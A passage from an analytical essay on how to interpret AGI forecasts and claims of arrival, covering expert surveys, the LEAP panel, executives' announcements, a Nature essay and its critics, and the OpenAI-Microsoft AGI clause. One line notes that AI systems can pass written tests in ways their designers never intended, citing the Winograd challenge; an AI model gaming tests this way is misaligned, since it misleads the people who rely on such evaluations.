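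The choice of headline date can therefore matter more than several years of news. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2059 as its headline date, since recalculated as 2060, and called it "biasedly" incomplete because it left out the answers about occupations. AI Impacts' later analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the answers to both wordings and gives a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. This range is a good summary if both groups were forecasting the same event, but it describes neither group's forecast if one was thinking about what machines could do and the other about what employers would do.

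The abbreviation HLMI can also hide a change of definition. AI Impacts uses it for "high-level machine intelligence". A separate survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used it for "human-level machine intelligence", which required machines collectively to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is easier than doing every task, and the definition has no cost requirement. A single line through "HLMI" dates from 2016, 2019 and 2022 may therefore connect forecasts of different events.

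### Milestones that had already been met

The surveys also ask about narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Scott Alexander graded 32 of them in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the 2016 respondents were too early on six and too late on six, which suggests no overall bias in either direction. The 2022 respondents were too late on all nine that had happened by the time he wrote.

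Three of the nine had happened before the 2022 survey even began.

| Milestone | Year met, according to Alexander | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Group previously unknown objects into classes | 2021 | mid-2020 | 2025 |
| Write Python code for algorithms like quicksort | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |

Alexander's tables are inconsistent about two other milestones. One table lists building a three-dimensional scene from a video as met by 2021, and transcribing speech as well as a person as met by 2022. The other lists both as unmet. The survey ran from June to early August 2022, so the speech milestone may have been met too late to count. That makes three clear cases out of 32, and at most five.

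The survey's definition of feasibility arguably raises the number. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in less than a year if it chose to. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges credited it with five more milestones, including answering factual questions better than an expert. Those tasks must already have been feasible by this definition when respondents predicted they would take between four and ten years.

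The experts got this wrong, perhaps because they didn't know what machines could do, because they read the milestones strictly, or because the standard has drifted since 2016.

A strict reading is most plausible for poker. The program Pluribus had beaten professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, but a respondent could reasonably think that winning a tournament takes more than that. A strict reading is harder to justify for a program that writes quicksort.

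If the AI effect had made people raise their standards, forecasts for milestones already met should have moved later by more than the rest. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecasts for the three met milestones moved eight years later for poker, the most of any milestone, four and a half years later for grouping objects, and one year earlier for quicksort. The median forecast change for the other 29 was three years later. These three cases are weak evidence that standards rose, though they don't rule it out. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016, so the averages can't show that any individual had become stricter.

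Ignorance, combined with a habit of guessing, is the explanation that fits best. AI research is specialised, and in the 2023 round each respondent was asked about only four tasks, which could easily lie outside their field. Alexander suggests that people without a considered view give a waiting time that sounds reasonable, such as five years for something fairly hard, whatever the year is. Over six years, respondents who kept to a date would show no slip, and respondents who always gave the same wait would show a slip of six years. The median slip was three years, halfway between the two. In the model of a rising standard, this would look like k = 0.5 even if nobody had raised a standard.

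So experts can fail to record an arrival because they haven't heard of it. This would lower the detection probability d, as the AI effect does, but probably by much less for AGI than for a poker program, since AGI would be much bigger news.

### A date that depends on a majority

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every few weeks or months. LEAP's AGI question counts AGI as having arrived once most panelists agree that it exists. By its definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people with an exceptional record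 of prediction.

People can easily leave out the condition when they quote the date. If the chance of agreement is 80%, and the chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all is 50%, then the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), which must be later than 2050. This calculation is approximate because it combines two group medians, but it shows that the date is not comparable with an ordinary 50% date.

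Agreement can also come long after a machine meets the written definition. If a system meets it in 2040, and 30% of panelists accept this at once and another 5% of the panel accept it each year, there is no majority until 2045. If the rest keep adding requirements as fast as machines improve, there may never be a majority, and the case would fall within the 20% where AGI "does not arrive" before 2100. An answer of 80% could therefore come from an expert who is certain that machines will meet the definition but sees a 20% chance that colleagues will never admit it, or from one who is certain that colleagues would admit it but sees a 20% chance that machines will never meet the definition.

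If a record counts AGI as having arrived only when a majority of experts agree, it can leave out the view of a large minority who think it already has. In an October 2026 poll, the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks they were not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years. Even if everyone in both groups agreed by late 2028 that one existed, they would make up only 46.6%. The poll is small and its definition is easier to meet than LEAP's, so we can't infer from it how LEAP's members would vote.

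There is still a good case for letting experts decide. AI systems can pass written tests in ways the designers never intended, as happened with the Winograd challenge, and a panel can refuse to count such a pass. It can also consider evidence nobody anticipated when the question was written. Like the Manifold market on weak AGI, it doesn't depend on anyone staging a particular test. For some other events, the Forecasting Research Institute doesn't need its members' agreement. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for example, defines a major harm as one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

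The institute could separate the two kinds of doubt by asking each panelist when a system will meet the written definition and when most of the panel will agree that it has. The difference between the two dates would be the panel's estimate of how long it will take to recognize such a system.

Forecasts about what a panel will think are also easy to misreport. One LEAP question asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had developed much as in a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to a reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this as the probability of the scenario and reworded it after criticism. An expected share of panelists is different from a probability. A forecaster who is sure that exactly 23% of panelists will choose the scenario would answer 23% but give it no chance of winning a majority. The answer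 would also be 23% if the forecaster saw a 23% chance that all panelists would choose it and otherwise expected none to.

### New people, new beliefs and new readings

When the forecast date changes from one survey to the next, the respondents may be different, their beliefs about AI may have changed, or they may interpret the same words differently. Asking for forecasts under both an old and a new definition doesn't help here, because AI Impacts kept the wording the same and any change in meaning came from how respondents interpreted it.

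Changes in who responded probably explain little of the large drop between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts extended the survey from two publication venues to six, but people from the new venues gave similar answers. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than the rest, the largest difference between groups that Grace and colleagues highlight. A rise of 20 percentage points in their share would have moved the date by roughly two years.

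The sample is more worrying in the latest round. The response rate was 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022, but only 10% in 2024. Portfolio reports that the authors think researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The answers were also about 21 months old when they were published.

Changes in the answers to the same question may still be more reliable than the dates. From 2022 to 2023, the expected wait fell from 38 years to 24 when the question was about every task, and from 142 to 93 when it was about every occupation, a drop of about a third in both cases. In the 2024 round, it fell by another quarter for tasks and a fifth for occupations. Two groups that disagreed by decades about the date seem to have responded to the news in much the same way. They had not done so before 2022,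 when the wait for tasks shortened while the wait for occupations grew.

Changes in what respondents believe about AI progress are harder to separate from changes in how they read the question. In 2016 "every task" may have brought to mind driving and translation, and by 2024, with chatbots doing much of people's writing, respondents may have thought first of running a project for a year. Their forecast date could stay the same if they expected faster progress but also read the question as demanding more. To detect a change in reading, AI Impacts could describe the same few imaginary systems in every survey and ask whether each would count as high-level machine intelligence. If fewer respondents accepted a description in 2028 than in 2026, and the two groups were otherwise alike, respondents would be reading the term more strictly.

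## Public claims that AGI has arrived, and contracts that depended on it

Few people who publicly announce that a particular system is AGI give a criterion that someone else could apply. A forecaster therefore learns more from their announcements about how people use the label than about the systems.

### What the speakers meant by AGI

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of AGI. They took their definition of intelligence, which included reasoning, planning and learning from experience, from a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists. Aguilera Briones (2026) recalls in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that people largely agreed about what the model did but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. Microsoft had invested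 heavily in OpenAI and benefited from enthusiasm about GPT-4, but it stood to lose if the model was officially AGI, because its contract gave it no rights to such a system.

Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig required only generality for AGI. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they compared language models with ENIAC, a 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though today's computers are far faster and more reliable. If the comparison holds, mistakes don't disqualify the models as AGI, just as slowness doesn't disqualify ENIAC as a general-purpose computer. Agüera y Arcas works for Google, which builds such models and benefits if people see them as historic.

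When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that people know AGI when they see it and that he had now seen it, a criterion nobody else can apply. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, called o3 a "jagged" AGI, excellent at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others. A forecaster whose definition requires human-level reliability throughout would consider "jagged AGI" a contradiction. Neither man was selling o3, though both write about AI for a large readership.

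Executives of AI companies have more at stake. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has speculated that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. She pointed out that Claude could code about as well as the company's best engineers, but this is evidence about only one occupation.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes him saying "I think it might be about this model". He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, then ended the briefing by welcoming everyone to the AGI era. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) treated this as a declaration, while Android Authority stressed that OpenAI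 wasn't officially calling Astra AGI, so two people compiling a list of declarations could record the same briefing differently.

OpenAI's leaders also disagreed with each other. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese analysis, collects three answers they gave within ten days about whether the company had reached AGI. Altman said OpenAI was not quite there, but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the company 80% of the way to AGI. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level, spiritual concept.

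Three days after the briefing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more Nvidia processors, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He didn't define AGI. Marcus replied hours later that this was "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester. Huang had already declared AGI's arrival once that year, as TechSpot (2026) points out. He had then cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, which contradicts his later claim that AGI arrived with Astra.

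None of these speakers tried to show that a machine outperformed humans at most economically valuable work, the standard in OpenAI's Charter, so all of them were using an easier standard or no definite one. Yet Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or a machine with a soul. Because the term is becoming looser in some uses and stricter in others, a count of declarations per year can't show how close machines have come to any one threshold.

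### The *Nature* essay and its critics

The most careful claim of arrival came from four academics with no model to sell. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in *Nature*, argued that it does. (One of them is the linguist Leon Bergen, not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.)

Chen and colleagues begin by assuming that humans have general intelligence, then ask what evidence persuades us that a particular person has it. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The lowest consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the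 best language models already meet the first two, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly all humans. In *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* they also accuse sceptics of holding hypotheses that "retreat before each new success". They conclude that some artificial systems are generally intelligent by "reasonable standards", in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

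Their appeal to fairness is strong. If an exam result is evidence of general intelligence in a student, a critic needs a reason to ignore the same result from a machine. One reason is that human abilities tend to come together, so we can safely assume that an olympiad medallist can also remember last week and learn a new job. Language models have a different mixture of strengths. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, which almost no human medallist would do. The same medal is therefore weaker evidence of what else the machine can do.

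*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" in their essay. The distinction matters to a forecaster because a machine could have general intelligence in their sense and still fail to meet the written criteria of an AGI forecast.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term "AGI". They argue that it originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and that this meaning stayed broadly stable for many years. They say some people have since redefined it as high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of paid work. They add that a benchmark isolates narrow skills.

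They also argue that behaviour alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs of people, and the birds could then sort new ones, but nobody concluded that pigeons reason abstractly. In one study, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict by different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently.

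The pigeons show that a single skill can mislead, but Chen and colleagues rely on many skills. The news study is better evidence, though it doesn't really depend on the point about hidden mechanisms, because answering confidently when one should withhold judgement is a failure of behaviour that a good test could detect.

### The early definitions

The two sides disagree about history, so it helps to look at the definitions that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite. The oldest is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their formal version,

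intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. Simple environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues have one good argument under this definition. Conversation and olympiads are a small, human selection from all possible environments, so success at them is little evidence of success in the rest. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI version 3 are closer to what Legg and Hutter had in mind. Models scored close to zero on them in the spring of 2026, though Astra's results in September weaken this evidence.

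The definition doesn't help them in two other respects. V depends only on what the agent does, so a critic who also cares about the process inside the machine is adding a requirement. The formula also gives every agent a number but sets no threshold for AGI, and nobody can calculate the number exactly because there is no general method for finding K. Neither side can therefore use the formula to prove that a system has or hasn't reached AGI.

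In substance, the other two definitions the critics cite support their case. Goertzel's 2014 account emphasised open-ended learning, which is hard to reconcile with a model that can't store what it learns. GPT-5 fell well short of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. But Marcus helped to write that definition, so it gives his view little independent support. It also relies on a fixed set of tests, an approach that he and his fellow critics warn against.

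Their claim of a stable historical meaning is the weakest part of the reply. According to Aguilera Briones, a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about practical work, so economic definitions are not new either. Chen and colleagues did choose an easier standard than several early ones, but they did not abandon a standard that everyone had shared.

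The reply's economic evidence is also open to question, because it depends on whether firms adopt AI as well as on what it can do. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns.

### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, a declaration of AGI could have changed Microsoft's rights under its agreement with OpenAI. The companies became partners in July 2019, and their agreement treated AGI as the point at which those rights would end. OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the licences were meant to pay for building AGI. The table shows how the terms changed.

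| Date | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | The Charter's definition, by implication | Not stated | Microsoft's partnership covered only earlier technology |
| 2023, OpenAI's public terms | The Charter's definition | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would exclude AGI |
| 2023, as reported in December 2024 | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Not reported | Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology |
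| October 2025 | A contractual definition that the companies did not publish | OpenAI, then an independent expert panel | Microsoft would lose its share of revenue, its exclusive rights and its access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nothing in the announced terms | Nobody | Fixed dates apply instead |

VentureBeat quotes the public terms of 2023, under which six board members would have decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The profit figure is less certain, because it comes from The Information, a technology news site that had seen documents OpenAI gave to investors. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, reproduces the key passage, in which the figure is the maximum profit the earliest investors were entitled to. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the figure as an addition to the Charter's wording,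 not a replacement. OpenAI and Microsoft don't mention it in their announcements of October 2025, February 2026 and April 2026.

Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then, or in 2030 if that came sooner. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 and now included models built after AGI, so a declaration already mattered much less. In February 2026 the two companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged, but they still didn't say what the definition was (OpenAI, 2026).

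Two months later Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence would be non-exclusive and run until 2032, and that OpenAI would share revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both take the quoted phrase to mean that the clause is gone. They are very probably right about the revenue share. It is less certain that they are right about the research methods, which the announcement doesn't mention.

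While it lasted, the panel could have provided unusually good evidence that AGI had arrived, but only weak evidence that it had not. It could reject a premature declaration, but it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made one. Suppose OpenAI would have declared half of all true arrivals and the panel would have confirmed 80% of those declarations, so that d = 0.4. Suppose also that OpenAI would have wrongly declared AGI in 20% of cases where no system had crossed the threshold, and the panel would have confirmed 10% of those declarations, so that f = 0.02. In the earlier example of "soon" and "late", a verified declaration would have raised the probability of "soon" from 50% to 83%, but silence would have lowered it only to 43%.

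### How money moves the definition

The clause gave the two companies opposite interests in when AGI was declared. If, hypothetically, OpenAI earned $30 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it, declaring AGI a year earlier would let OpenAI keep $6 billion that would otherwise go to Microsoft. Their chief executives' opinions in 2025 matched those interests. According to Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella doubted that anybody could achieve it. Both may have been sincere, but a forecaster who could have predicted their opinions from their companies' interests learns little about AI from hearing them.

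A profit threshold also makes the date depend on business conditions. A system that earns $20 billion in profit a year takes five years to reach $100 billion. If price competition halves that profit, it takes ten years, even though the system is just as intelligent. The reported wording requires only the ability to generate the profits, so someone would also have had to forecast them. Fletcher and Khan suggest that such a threshold may reward postponement, vagueness about what systems can do, and shifting definitions.

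By contrast, Elon Musk's lawyers claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI, Fletcher and Khan report. If a court had agreed and applied the public terms of 2023, those models would have fallen outside Microsoft's licence. Musk runs a competing AI company. So within three years, one party had a financial interest in AGI having arrived in 2023, while another had an interest in it not arriving.

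Interests outside the contract are just as mixed. Huang sells more chips if customers think a new era has begun. OpenAI raises money on the promise of building AGI, which gives it a reason to say the goal is still ahead, but it also launches products, which gives it a reason to say the goal has been reached. Altman's "not quite" came a week before the launch of a product that a bolder claim might have helped to sell, so it deserves somewhat more weight than Brockman's welcome. But Altman also promised AGI within months, so his statement wasn't entirely against his interest.

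Brockman spoke four months after the companies had removed the clause. Huxiu reports this sequence but declines to infer a motive, which is sensible because companies change contracts for many reasons. In 2025, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel and put billions of dollars in dispute. By September 2026, nobody had to verify the claim or pay because of it, so the same words were weaker evidence that AGI had arrived.

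### Three explanations of the dispute

Claims that AGI has arrived have become more common, and so have arguments about them. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared this to driving to the Bay Area. Someone leaving Chicago can head for "the Bay Area" without knowing whether it includes Santa Cruz, and the question comes up only when they are nearly there. Similarly, the vagueness of "AGI" did no harm while every machine fell far short of every definition.

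If this is right, non-arrival is now poor evidence, though it used to be good evidence. Suppose machines meet the easiest common definition of AGI in 2024 and the hardest in 2039. A forecaster in 1985 who thought AGI was between 30 and 80 years away could ignore the 15-year gap between those dates. For a forecaster in 2026, the gap is most of the uncertainty, and the lack of general agreement that AGI has arrived shows only that machines haven't met the hardest definition. The growing dispute over whether it has arrived would be a sign that machines are close.

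Huxiu draws the opposite conclusion from the same dispute. It argues that people would have stopped arguing if a machine had reached AGI, so the disagreement proves that AGI isn't here. This reasoning works if the definition of AGI is so demanding that nobody could deny a machine had met it, but under a modest definition, such as generality alone, people can go on arguing for years after a machine qualifies.

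Irving's comparison fits the timing, but publicity and investment grew over the same years and could have caused the dispute on their own. The definitions also differ much more than the comparison suggests. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought that AGI already existed by the poll's easier definition, while the experts on the LEAP panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI by the panel's harder one.

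A different explanation is that AGI was never a milestone. The builders of the first atomic bomb could see at once whether it worked, and its effects were immediate. A machine that crosses some threshold of ability has no such immediate effect. Firms have to build products around it, train their staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity and computers. Nobody can tell on the day of release whether a system will transform the economy, so any worthwhile judgement that it was AGI has to come later.

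On this view, the lack of an upheaval is almost no evidence about whether machines have the ability. Suppose only one in ten crossings of the AGI threshold leads to an upheaval within two years. Two quiet years then have a probability of 90% after a crossing and about 100% without one, a likelihood ratio of 0.9. The productivity figures that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite would be equally weak evidence against AGI. A forecaster should drop the AGI label and predict specific effects, such as the share of firms that use AI agents or the employment of young programmers.

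Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that the stock market barely reacted to Huang's announcement. This explanation predicts that, but investors may not have believed him, or may have bid up prices long before. The explanation also depends on effects arriving slowly because people adopt tools slowly. A system that could improve AI without much human help would not have to wait for other firms to reorganise, so a threshold might matter a great deal for it.

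Aguilera Briones thinks the concept is contested in principle. He draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who identified terms in politics, art and morality that competent people dispute endlessly because applying them is partly a way of praising something. "Intelligence" has several features of such terms. To show how this affects claims about AGI, he applies several kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

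The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on levels of capability, a psychological profile or how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result was inconclusive under an economic definition, which required evidence that machines were replacing labour. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so, as he acknowledges, other people should repeat the exercise before anyone relies on the details.

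If he is right, further progress won't bring agreement, and "AGI has not arrived" has no likelihood ratio until somebody picks a definition. Forecasters can still learn from non-arrival by considering each definition separately. Aguilera Briones would also have them record who wrote the definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may change it. The AGI clause would have done badly by these criteria, since the parties who stood to gain or lose had written the definition, kept it private and could amend it by mutual agreement.

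But contested terms can acquire settled meanings. Astronomers argued about what a planet was until 2006, when they voted on a definition and demoted Pluto. Some people still object, but anyone can now work out whether a newly found body qualifies. Aguilera Briones accepts that a convention might emerge for AGI, though he doubts that governments could rely on it.

Later evidence could help separate these explanations. If the term "AGI" is vague only near its boundary, the dispute should fade once machines are well past every proposed boundary, just as nobody argues about whether downtown San Francisco is in the Bay Area. If the concept is contested in principle, some people will still refuse to call a machine AGI after it has completed Marcus and Brundage's tasks, earned full marks by Hendrycks and colleagues' criteria and outperformed humans at most paid work. If AGI was never a milestone,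 people may all agree that it has arrived and find that this changes none of their plans.
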